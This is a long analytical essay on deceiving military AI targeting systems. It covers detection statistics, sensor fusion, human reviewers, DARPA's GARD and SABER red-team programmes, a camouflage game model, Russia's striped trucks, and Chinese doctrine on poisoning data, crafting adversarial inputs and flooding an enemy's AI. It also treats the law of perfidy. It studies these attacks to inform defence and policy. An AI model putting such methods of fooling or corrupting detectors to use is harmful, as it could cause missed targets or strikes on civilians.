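According to Calatrava and colleagues, varying the radar's signal from pulse to pulse can disrupt the radar's own processing and leave false peaks in the output. Methods that avoid this problem either need much more computing or follow a pattern that a sophisticated jammer may learn. Some jammers record part of a pulse and replay it before the pulse ends. Changes between pulses don't stop them, so the radar has to vary the signal within each pulse too.

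All of these defences depend on secrecy, and so does much of the protection against stand-ins. RAND advises guarding parameters and training data first, and weighing the cost against the benefit. In Mamede and colleagues' tests, attackers also gained from matching the target's design or pretraining, so an army that starts from a public pretrained model may want to keep its choice of model secret too.

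### Evidence over time

To hide a vehicle from video, a deceiver has to fool the detector in frame after frame. RAND's figure of one detection every 3.3 seconds assumes a pattern that works in 99 per cent of frames and a camera that records 30 frames a second. The pattern then fails in 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second, or once every 1/0.3 = 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle.

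If errors in successive frames are independent, the vehicle has only a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of going undetected for 10 seconds. If instead the view changes so slowly that all 30 frames in each second give the same result, 10 seconds contain only ten separate chances to find the vehicle, and it has a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of going undetected. The detector still averages 0.3 detections a second, but they come 30 at a time, about 100 seconds apart. In general, if L successive frames share a result, the average wait for a detection is about 3.3 × L seconds. A long wait may not matter for a surveillance aircraft that circles for an hour, but it does for a drone in the last seconds of an attack.

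The observer can't act on every detection, because a detector that wrongly reports a vehicle in one frame in a thousand would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds at 30 frames a second. The observer might instead require at least three detections in a group of ten frames. If errors are independent, a pattern that hides a vehicle in 99 per cent of frames would then expose it about once every 49 minutes instead of every 3.3 seconds. If errors last a whole second, correct detections also come in runs, so the stricter rule would expose the vehicle almost as often as acting on single detections. The best rule therefore depends on how long errors last, which the observer can learn only from video of real attempts at deception.

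Some civilian systems already use memory in this way. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems in cars commonly remember a sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. But memory helps an attacker who wants to show a false sign, because one false detection may last until the car has passed. Vehicles are harder to remember than signs because the system has to predict where they have moved.

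### Combining sensors

How much fusion helps depends on whether the sensors make mistakes at the same time. Suppose an observer has three sensors, and a deceiver can fool each of them with a probability of 0.3. If their errors are independent, the deceiver fools at least two with a probability of

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If three sensors are each fooled 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them fails 21.6 per cent of the time. If the same conditions always fool all three together, the vote fails 30 per cent of the time, which is no better than using one sensor.

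The observer can also choose a stricter or looser rule. The table assumes that errors are independent and uses the same value, 0.3, for hiding a real target and for passing off a decoy.

| Sensors that must report a target | Chance of missing a hidden target | Chance of accepting a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three | 65.7% | 2.7% |

If a system accepts any single detection, hiding from it is very difficult, but it will also accept about two in three decoys. Such a loose rule suits a system that decides where to send another sensor, because a false alarm only leads to a second look. Stricter rules are safer for a system that fires.

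RAND is optimistic about sensor fusion because a printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on a radar or a radio receiver. Researchers have since designed objects to fool both a camera and a fused system. Sensors can also fail together when no one is trying to deceive them. Zhang and colleagues cite as an example the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

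The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The camera didn't detect the woman until two seconds before impact. According to RAND, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. A situation that is unusual for one classifier, such as a person walking a bicycle where nobody is supposed to cross, can easily be unusual for another.

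The software made this worse by treating the woman as a new object every time her label changed and deleting the record of her earlier positions. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still. Her label changed at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision, so the software never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. RAND, citing the accident investigators, reports that this would have prevented the collision.

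A deceiver could exploit the same fault with a pattern that keeps a classifier's label changing, even if the classifier never settles on a particular wrong one. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a system that keeps a record of the objects around it and matches each new detection to one of them, whatever label the detection receives. But such a record can also carry errors forward. Range gate pull-off, the jamming technique that draws a radar's tracking away from an aircraft, works because the tracker uses each echo to predict where the next will appear.

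### Human reviewers

The Uber car also had an operator supervising it, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone. RAND's imagined surveillance system relies on people to confirm every detection of an important target, but RAND did not test how well they would do it.

Experiments outside the military give reason for doubt. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse at monitoring than participants without the aid, missing events it failed to point out and sometimes following its advice even when it contradicted reliable instruments.

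Reviewers also do worse when real targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Decoys make real targets rarer among a classifier's alarms, so they might make reviewers more likely to dismiss a real one. Trained analysts may do better than these volunteers, but they would also work longer shifts against an enemy trying to fool them.

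Suppose a classifier mistakes 100 decoys for launchers, and a careful reviewer would reject 80 of them. If the reviewer accepts the classifier's answer without checking half the time, the number rejected drops to 40. If there is also only time to review half of the alarms, it drops to 20. A system that fires on the unreviewed alarms has then lost most of its protection against decoys, while one that discards them lets real launchers escape.

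Human review is most useful where people and software make different mistakes. An analyst can easily see a brightly patterned sheet on the roof of a Jeep, even if it stops a detector from finding the Jeep. An inflatable launcher or a false radar echo may fool both. Analysts who check only the detector's detections will never see the vehicles it missed, so they also need to check some of the images in which it found nothing.

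### Red teams

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. The first, described in DARPA's *GARD* (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), sought defences against broad categories of attack instead of one attack at a time. Its researchers released a virtual testbed called Armory; a software toolbox of attacks and defences; and APRICOT, the set of photographs of printed patches on which PAD did so well. According to DARPA (2021), the toolbox also covers data poisoning and model theft.

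The programme was due to end in the 2024 fiscal year. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. A DARPA official called the defences state of the art but gave no measured results. Tests by Zheng and colleagues, published in 2025, suggest that the original problem remained, since most defences still worked much better against some patches than others.

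The second programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), attacks complete vehicles instead of models on a computer. DARPA's *SABER* says that theoretical attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to battlefield systems is largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers in laboratories usually control the data and have access to the model's inner workings. The claim about operational settings concerns attacks on AI models and their data, not decoys in general, which armies had long used in war. The lack of demonstrated attacks is also no evidence that the systems are safe, because nobody had properly tested them.

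*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a program that plans to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses, and test it in two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle that may carry cameras, thermal imagers, radar, lidar and satellite navigation. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone with a camera and perhaps a thermal imager fail in a reconnaissance or strike mission. Only a strike mission would come close to testing a targeting system.

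The red team can alter the surroundings, jam sensors, break into computers or corrupt training data. Bastian, who managed the programme, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access for the red team: white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box. Comparing results across these levels should show how much secrecy protects a real system. RAND could estimate this only with small pictures of cars and dogs. The exercises will also include decisions by a human supervisor.

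DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ sum to one. The aim is to raise R by 40 per cent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

Suppose the weights are equal, the attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 10 to 6 kilometres an hour, and T and C are both 0.5. Then P is 0.6 and R is about 1.9. If the red team later halves the time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, R rises to about 2.7, an increase of 45 per cent. It would beat the target without doing any more damage, so anyone who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is should look at P. (For the drone, Bastian's slides use the mission failure rate in the top half of P, which would make R fall as the attacks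 improved. They presumably mean the success rate under attack.)

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for the programme in February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the programme's schedule runs from the first contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would end in about March 2027. As of December 2026, DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results. It will share findings with the teams that supply the vehicles, but improving their defences is outside the programme's scope. Researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish, so the failure rates may stay secret even after the exercises.

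## The race between deceivers and observers

A defence that passes every test may still fail later, because the deceiver can switch to a signature the classifier hasn't learned. The observer can then retrain the classifier, and the deceiver can switch again. A simple game shows why neither side can settle on one method.

### A game with two patterns

Suppose the deceiver can paint its trucks in pattern A or pattern B, and the observer can train its classifier against only one of them. The classifier detects 90 per cent of the trucks if it was trained against their pattern, and 30 per cent if it wasn't.

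| | Observer trains against A | Observer trains against B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver uses A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Deceiver uses B | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the trucks wear A and the observer trains against A, the deceiver does better by switching to B. The observer then does better by training against B, which makes the deceiver want to go back to A.

The deceiver can escape this cycle by choosing at random. If it uses A with probability q, the observer's detection rate is

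- 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q by training against A
- 0.3q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.6q by training against B

When q is 0.7, the observer trains against A and detects 72 per cent of the trucks. When q is 0.2, it trains against B and detects 78 per cent. The two choices give the same result, 60 per cent, only when q is 0.5, so the observer then gains nothing by favouring one. If the observer trains against each pattern with probability 0.5, the deceiver can't get detection below 60 per cent, so both sides randomise and detection settles at that rate.

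The two sides don't always split their choices evenly between the patterns. Suppose the classifier detects only 70 per cent of trucks in pattern B even after training against it. The deceiver should then use B 60 per cent of the time, the observer should train against B equally often, and detection settles at 54 per cent. The deceiver still uses A the other 40 per cent of the time because, if it always used B, the observer would always train against B and detect 70 per cent.

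Both versions assume that each side commits before it knows the other's choice. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, call this a Nash game and contrast it with a Stackelberg game, where one player sees the other's move before responding. In the first example, the observer detects 90 per cent of the trucks if it sees the paint before training its classifier, but only 30 per cent if the deceiver finds out what the classifier has learned before painting them. Anyone with a camera can see the paint, so in practice the observer can usually respond, but only after a delay.

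### Allowing for time

Suppose the deceiver brings out a new pattern every 30 days, and the observer needs 10 days to retrain. Detection is 30 per cent for the first 10 days and 90 per cent for the other 20, so the average is

(10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.9) / 30 = 0.7

If the observer always finishes retraining before the next change, the average detection rate is 0.9 − 0.6 × (days to retrain ÷ days between changes). If it never does, the rate stays at 30 per cent.

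| Days between new patterns | Retraining takes 5 days | Retraining takes 10 days | Retraining takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| 30 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 60% | 30% |
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 30% |

Average detection depends only on the ratio of retraining time to how long each pattern lasts, so halving the retraining time helps the observer as much as making every pattern last twice as long. The average can also be misleading, because a deceiver that repaints its trucks just before an offensive gets ten days of 30 per cent detection when it needs them most.

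The model leaves out several complications. A classifier can often learn two patterns at once, and it would detect 90 per cent of the trucks in either. The version with time needs a steady supply of new patterns, since a classifier that learned A in March will probably still recognise it in May. New patterns may also become less effective, because a classifier that has seen enough oddly painted trucks may learn to rely on their shape instead. The deceiver also has to repaint every truck, while the observer can copy one retrained classifier to every drone. The model doesn't include false alarms, which may rise as the observer trains the classifier to accept stranger-looking trucks.

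### How quickly an army can adapt

The ten days must cover everything from the first missed truck to the installation of new software. Zhang and colleagues divide this work into stages, using the American fighter pilot John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They estimate that developing a software patch or a new tactic takes days to weeks, and that deployment takes hours for software and weeks if people need training. They give no fixed estimate for noticing the problem, which depends on luck, how often someone checks the system's output, and whether there are statistical alerts.

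Suppose the observer takes 12 days to notice a new pattern, a week to develop a fix and a day to install it. If the deceiver changes the pattern every 30 days, the average detection rate is 50 per cent. Cutting installation to an hour raises the rate only to 52 per cent, but halving the time needed to notice raises it to 62 per cent. An army that can update its drones overnight may therefore gain little from doing so if nobody is checking what the drones miss.

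RAND compares this with electronic warfare in the Second World War, drawing on Alfred Price's history. It concludes that the most important factor in the radio and radar contest was speed in recognising that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrawing it and issuing a replacement.

In July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The British had held the strips back for more than a year, partly because they feared that Germany would copy them. German night fighters later recovered by using a radar with a longer wavelength, which the strips didn't match. The British could jam that radar only after they got hold of one in July 1944, when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake.

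Retraining a classifier is much faster than building a new radar, and Zhang and colleagues say that protecting a model against one specific attack is often trivial once someone has detected it. But deception can be harder to notice with a classifier than it was with radar. The German operators could see at once that something was wrong because their screens were full of echoes, whereas a classifier that misses a painted truck gives the same output as it would for an empty road.

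### Russia's striped trucks

In late May 2026, Russian bloggers began posting photographs of military trucks painted in bold, contrasting patterns. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two makes of heavy truck, the Ural and the KAMAZ, and at least two designs. One had roughly straight, zebra-like stripes, and another had leaf-like swirls. The paint covered almost everything, including the wheels.

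One blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine was using against Russian supply routes. Russia had reason to try this, since a monitoring project counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways during three weeks of May, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) explains that the Hornet's software can pick out possible targets, which an operator then confirms or changes. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, said that a human always authorises the strike.

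The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, but they have to work differently. Dazzle paint was meant to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and speed before they fired a torpedo that they couldn't steer. A drone can correct its course until it hits, so misjudging a truck's heading hardly matters. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the stripes work by making the trucks unlike the pictures from which the classifier learned. Nobody has reported that Russia optimised the stripes against a copy of the Hornet's software.

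Humphreys expected any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life". According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he said the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint. Ukraine can produce some of these images itself. Newdick notes that engineers can train such software in a digital environment, and Ukraine has captured enough Russian trucks to paint and photograph one.

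Retraining could even make the paint a liability. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck, so engineers could train drones to look for stripes. But Russia could then paint stripes on a few wrecks as decoys. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. She also doubted that the paint would help much against drones that rely mainly on thermal cameras.

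Stripes also make a truck easier for people to spot, which matters because people still fly most drones. Suppose the paint cuts detection by software from 90 to 30 per cent but raises detection by human operators from 50 to 80 per cent. The paint would lower the truck's overall chance of being spotted only if software did the searching on more than a third of flights. In July, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) described battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators, but predicted that AI would soon take over more of the work.

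No one has published a measurement of whether the paint worked. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk said on 3 June that it would not stop his unit from burning the trucks, though he would presumably have said this even if the paint worked. Several Russian bloggers were also sceptical, and one channel reported that the AI systems Perplexity, Gemini and Grok all recognised a striped truck and noticed the camouflage. This is a poor test of the Hornet, because those systems run on large computers and the drone has to carry its own. Still, it suggests that the paint exploits a weakness of small or narrowly trained classifiers and may stop working as drones carry better ones.

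A proper test would compare the share of striped trucks and the share of plain trucks that the same drones detected on the same roads. Pictures of burning striped trucks show only that the paint doesn't always work.

The evidence for an earlier Russian trick is little better. In 2023, Russia laid car tyres across the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it. She gave no figures, and used the planes as an example in a wider discussion of AI and data. Newdick also reports that she worried programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time adapting to one pattern, only for the next to undo the work.

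### China's counter-AI doctrine

Painted trucks are an improvised response to one drone. China's military has a more systematic approach, which treats an enemy's AI as a set of targets. Singer and Graham, writing in Defense One, describe an article that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, published in May 2025. It divides an AI system into three parts and recommends attacking them all at once:

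- **Data:** corrupt what the system learns from and what its sensors record, for example with coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar or heat signature of another, or even imitate its engine vibration
- **Algorithms:** use crafted inputs and logical tricks to exploit the model's weaknesses, or interfere with its reward signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches
- **Computing power:** destroy data centres and communications links, or flood the system with more signals than it can process

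Flooding works even against a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose a system can examine 1,000 objects an hour, and its sensors normally pick up 500. If the deceiver adds 4,500 false objects an hour and the system can't tell beforehand which are worth examining, it will examine only about a fifth of the real ones.

Chinese writers worried about these weaknesses in their own systems before this doctrine appeared. One warned in PLA Daily (2020) that algorithms built on large amounts of data remain fragile when the data is poisoned. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen (2022) treated adversarial examples as both a danger and a way to delay an opponent's attacks. Chen works at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research institute.

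Chinese military institutions have also published experiments. Duan, He and colleagues (2024), in *针对图像分类的鲁棒物理域对抗伪装* ("Robust physical adversarial camouflage against image classification"), designed a pattern to cover a whole object. Several of them work at army universities. On small 3D-printed models, the pattern made a classifier give a wrong label chosen by the team about 66 per cent of the time. It also succeeded 42 per cent of the time against a commercial classifier whose workings the team couldn't see, which is striking because a chosen wrong label is harder to produce than just any error. The team did not test the pattern on detectors or real vehicles.

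In *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe research on camouflage against AI reconnaissance as urgent. They work at the academy that develops China's launch vehicles, which suggests an interest in hiding objects larger than trucks, though they don't name a specific target in their abstract.

Chinese forces have already used some of this in training. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills, and the exercise at Zhurihe used decoy guns against AI-assisted targeting. Chinese companies sell equipment that generates false radar targets, as well as camouflage that they say works against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras together. According to a January 2026 *People's Daily* article, summarised by Chinascope, AI-driven electronic warfare is moving from experiments to active deployment,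 and the article lists AI-generated decoys among the countermeasures. All of these claims come from people with something to promote, so they are better evidence of what China's military wants to be able to do than of what it can do.

In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese naval journal in 2026, Zhang fears that Chinese decision software could predict where Taiwan will hide its forces, and urges the navy to respond with polluted data and tactical lures.

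The publicly known American programmes mostly protect American systems. They include GARD, SABER and TrojAI, the US intelligence research agency's programme to find ways to detect backdoors in models. These programmes reveal little about offensive work, which any country would have reason to keep secret. According to an article from the US National Defense University's publisher, NDU Press (2026), the competition to degrade and defeat enemy analytics is already under way and accelerating, although soldiers know it less well than other kinds of military competition.

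Russia's and Ukraine's efforts are easier to see in the field than in doctrine. Besides using stripes and tyres, Russia has painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields to misdirect strikes. The Brave1 spokesperson said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers keep adapting to it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described both countries as racing to field AI drones, which gives each a growing reason to learn how to fool the other's drones.

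### Hiders and finders

In the simple game the two sides are evenly matched. People have long disagreed about whether, among real armies, technology favours finders or hiders.

Geist and Blumenthal argued in 2019 that hiders benefit from knowing their own forces and from the difficulty of combining data from many sensors to track many targets. Software can do this only by approximation, and it depends on assumptions about how targets behave. A deceiver can try to make those assumptions wrong, in which case even a perfect reasoner will reach the wrong conclusion. They thought deception hadn't already come to dominate war because armies had planned it haphazardly and commanders were reluctant to divert resources from fighting. Software that planned deceptions automatically, which they called a "fog of war machine", might solve the planning problem.

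Geist took the argument further in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war. Some strategists fear that AI will find a country's mobile missile launchers and so make a disarming first strike possible. Geist replies that the same technology can help hide the launchers.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued the opposite in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They pointed out that sensors were becoming more varied and precise, could watch an area for longer, and could send back what they saw much faster. These changes make it harder to hide a launcher by moving it. Fast learning also helps the finders, because a disguise that fools one drone today may no longer work on any of them next month.

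A calculation helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an area holds 10 launchers and 990 ordinary trucks, and one sensor look flags 30 per cent of the launchers and 2 per cent of the trucks. That look flags about 3 launchers and 20 trucks, which is not much use. If the observer instead takes ten looks with independent errors, and acts only on objects flagged at least three times, it acts on about 6 launchers and fewer than one truck.

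But if good disguises hide the same launchers every time and the same decoy trucks raise an alarm every time, ten looks give the same 3 launchers and 20 trucks as one look. So more sensors help finders a great deal with accidental errors, but much less with errors a deceiver causes.

Geist and Blumenthal saw theoretical reasons to doubt that AI would get far beyond the limitations deep learning had when they wrote. That part of their case is much less convincing now, because AI has improved enormously. Their point about wrong assumptions has held up better, since altered pictures still fool the leading commercial models.

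The war in Ukraine offers evidence that favours both deceivers and observers, depending on where one looks. Near the front, observers seem to have the upper hand. A Small Wars Journal article quotes Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, as saying that "absolute transparency" has created a zone of death 10 to 15 kilometres deep. Burned trucks on Russia's supply routes suggest that drones are extending part of this danger much further behind the front. When many drones are watching a vehicle, it has few chances to pass for something else.

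Yet the same article argues that this transparency is incomplete. Decoy drones have drawn fire for years from defenders who knew that many of them were decoys. In August 2024, Ukraine surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region, even though drones and satellites were watching the border. Sensors can show that troops are gathering without showing what they will do. The finders' advantage seems greatest for objects at short range and weakest for intentions.

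### Deception in a crisis

If hiders win, Geist and Blumenthal expect "a more jittery world". Neither attackers nor defenders would gain overall, because deception can help either and offers no protection against attacks that hit their targets. But states would lose the ability to judge the balance of power. If a country thinks its rival has between 50 and 150 launchers, a cautious planner prepares for 150. The rival sees those preparations and starts its own, and both end up more heavily armed than either wanted.

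The writer in PLA Daily argued in 2020 that AI leaves an opponent less time to react, which increases the temptation to strike first and threatens strategic stability. He saw the competition to adopt AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no major power dares to fall behind even if all of them think the technology is unreliable. Deception would make such haste more dangerous, particularly if false signals convinced a government that an attack had begun.

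But deception can also discourage a first strike. Suppose a country has 20 missile launchers, and an attacker expects a 0.95 probability of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of destroying them all, which a reckless leader might accept. If good decoys reduce the probability for each launcher to 0.7, the chance of destroying them all falls below one in a thousand. The attacker then has to expect retaliation, and the defender, less afraid of losing everything, has less reason to launch early. Deception therefore tends to make a crisis safer when it hides the forces a state would use to retaliate, but it makes a crisis more dangerous when it hides preparations for an attack.

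An August 2026 speech by Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, offers limited support for the gloomier view. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports his warning that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He was talking mainly about deepfakes and influence campaigns rather than spoofed sensors, and he linked them to war by saying that such doubt could weaken the "unity of effort" the United States needs to deter an attack. A counter-intelligence official in the same article comes closer to Geist and Blumenthal's argument, predicting that AI-generated deception will make every source of information suspect. Neither gave an example of a crisis that AI deception had made worse, so their warnings are informed opinion about a risk.

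Geist and Blumenthal add that even sincere attempts at openness could fail, because each side would suspect the other of showing it a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. Such suspicion is a serious problem for treaties that rely on satellites to count weapons. Inspectors on the ground are much harder to fool with paint or reflectors because they can examine a launcher up close. But American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases in 2020, and New START, the treaty that provided for the visits, expired in February 2026.

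## Errors, law and responsibility in autonomous targeting

An inspector can take a second look at a suspicious launcher, but an autonomous targeting system may attack because of a single wrong label.

### What a wrong label can cause

A launcher the attacker misses can keep firing, and an attacker who fires at a decoy wastes a weapon. Soldiers have always accepted some losses of both kinds.

An attack on civilians or on the attacker's own side is much worse, and it can happen without deception. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the returning aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew could have held fire, but they had very little time and trusted the system. An enemy could try to cause the same error, for instance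 by jamming the signals that aircraft use to identify themselves.

The enemy may also gain more from such an incident than from saving a few vehicles. In a letter to the US defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose access to allied bases and airspace after friendly fire or civilian deaths, which gives adversaries a reason to cause such incidents deliberately. He cites no known attempt, but the motive is plausible.

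Deception can also put a system out of use by making its users lose trust in it. Suppose a drone force destroys 40 vehicles a day, and a deceiver tricks one drone into hitting an ambulance. If commanders ground the drones for two weeks to investigate, 560 vehicles escape. The deceiver would have had to fool the drones 560 times to save that many vehicles by hiding them.

### The same error in every copy

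Suppose 100 drone pilots each have an independent 30 per cent chance of overlooking a painted truck. If each looks at a different truck, about 30 trucks escape, and the number will nearly always be between 20 and 40. Now suppose 100 drones carry the same classifier, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the paint fools it. The average is still 30 trucks, but either all 100 escape or none do. A commander can allow for 30 misses by sending spare drones, but spare drones with the same classifier don't help if the paint works.

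Real copies behave less uniformly than this, because each drone sees its truck from a different angle and distance. People with the same training also share errors, as the British radar operators did before the escape from Brest. But drones in service keep repeating an error until somebody notices it and updates them. If that takes 20 days, as in the earlier example, and the drones meet the pattern 20 times a day, they could make 400 errors before the update.

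An attack on a school would be discovered much sooner than a missed truck, and an army can correct every copy of the classifier that made the error. It could also give its drones several different classifiers, but it would have to train and test each one. Using different classifiers would limit shared errors only to the extent that a pattern designed to fool one fails to fool the others.

### Ruses, perfidy and three cases

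The main rules on deception in war are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts an older ban on killing or wounding an enemy treacherously.

Article 37 of the protocol permits ruses of war, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy without breaking the law of armed conflict. Its examples include camouflage, decoys and misinformation, so most of the methods described so far are lawful in themselves.

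The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something from attack, intending to betray that confidence. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is the standard example.

Before the battle of El Alamein in 1942, the British put canvas covers over tanks to make them look like trucks from the air. This was an ordinary ruse because an army truck is also a lawful target, so the disguise claimed no legal protection. A pattern that makes a classifier label a tank as a truck is an ordinary ruse for the same reason.

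The law is less clear if the label means a civilian lorry. Article 37 lists pretending to be a civilian as perfidy, but lawyers disagree about disguising military equipment as a civilian object. In 2015, Rogier Bartels argued that killing with equipment disguised this way is perfidious, and Kevin Jon Heller replied that it normally is not. On either view, Article 37 doesn't prohibit the disguise if a disguised tank only escapes attack and harms nobody.

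Suppose an army programs its drones never to attack ambulances, and its enemy paints a launcher with a pattern that makes the drones' classifier label it an ambulance. A person would see a launcher with odd paint. The launcher survives and later kills some of the army's soldiers.

The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study by legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations, discusses a similar case, in which malicious code enters an enemy commander's pacemaker by posing as a message from a legitimate medical source, then causes a heart attack. Most of the experts considered this perfidy, because the attacker had betrayed the confidence of the computer system. Others held that only a human being can have confidence, so misleading a machine without affecting anyone's perception is not perfidy.

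The majority's view better serves the purpose of the rule. Armies spare ambulances because they can usually trust that an ambulance is one. If enemies regularly disguise launchers as ambulances to exploit the instruction to spare them, armies will weaken or delete that instruction, and real ambulances will be in more danger. The deceiver has also betrayed the confidence of a human, the commander who relied on the instruction when activating the drone. The second view, however, stays closer to the ordinary meaning of "confidence", and a deceiver could add that the attacker chose to remove the people who would have seen through the paint.

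The protocol already protects some signals that only equipment can receive. For example, medical aircraft may identify themselves by radar transponder, and Article 38 prohibits misuse of such signals. Article 38 probably doesn't cover an optimised pattern, because that isn't one of the signals the protocol recognises.

Intent may decide many of these cases. If the deceiver's program searched for a pattern that the classifier would label "ambulance", the program's settings are good evidence that the deceiver meant to claim protection. If the program only lowered the score for "launcher", and "ambulance" got the highest score by chance, the deceiver did not intend to claim protection, at least until they found out and kept using the pattern. A prosecutor would also have to show that the perfidy caused the later deaths, which is harder if the launcher fired days afterwards.

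A deceiver might paint a pattern on a school to make it look like a depot, either to draw fire away from a real depot or to have the enemy blamed for killing children. This is not perfidy, because it makes a protected building look like a lawful target rather than the reverse. It is not a lawful ruse either, because ruses may not break other rules. The protocol requires each side to take constant care to spare civilians in its operations, and to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of fighting as far as feasible. Painting the school would breach these duties even if no drone attacked it.

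### Who is responsible for an induced error

The deceiver's breach does not release the attacker from its own obligations. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. If there is doubt about whether an army is using a school for military purposes, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. No planner is watching when an autonomous system attacks, so whoever activates the system must judge beforehand whether it can meet these requirements.

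Laboratory tests of accuracy may be a poor guide to that judgement. Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of the 20 depots in an area and 0.5 per cent of the 200 other large buildings. It flags about 18 depots and one other building, so about 5 per cent of its flags are wrong. If a deceiver disguises five of the other buildings well enough to be flagged 90 per cent of the time, about 23 per cent of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier hasn't changed and would pass the same tests as before.

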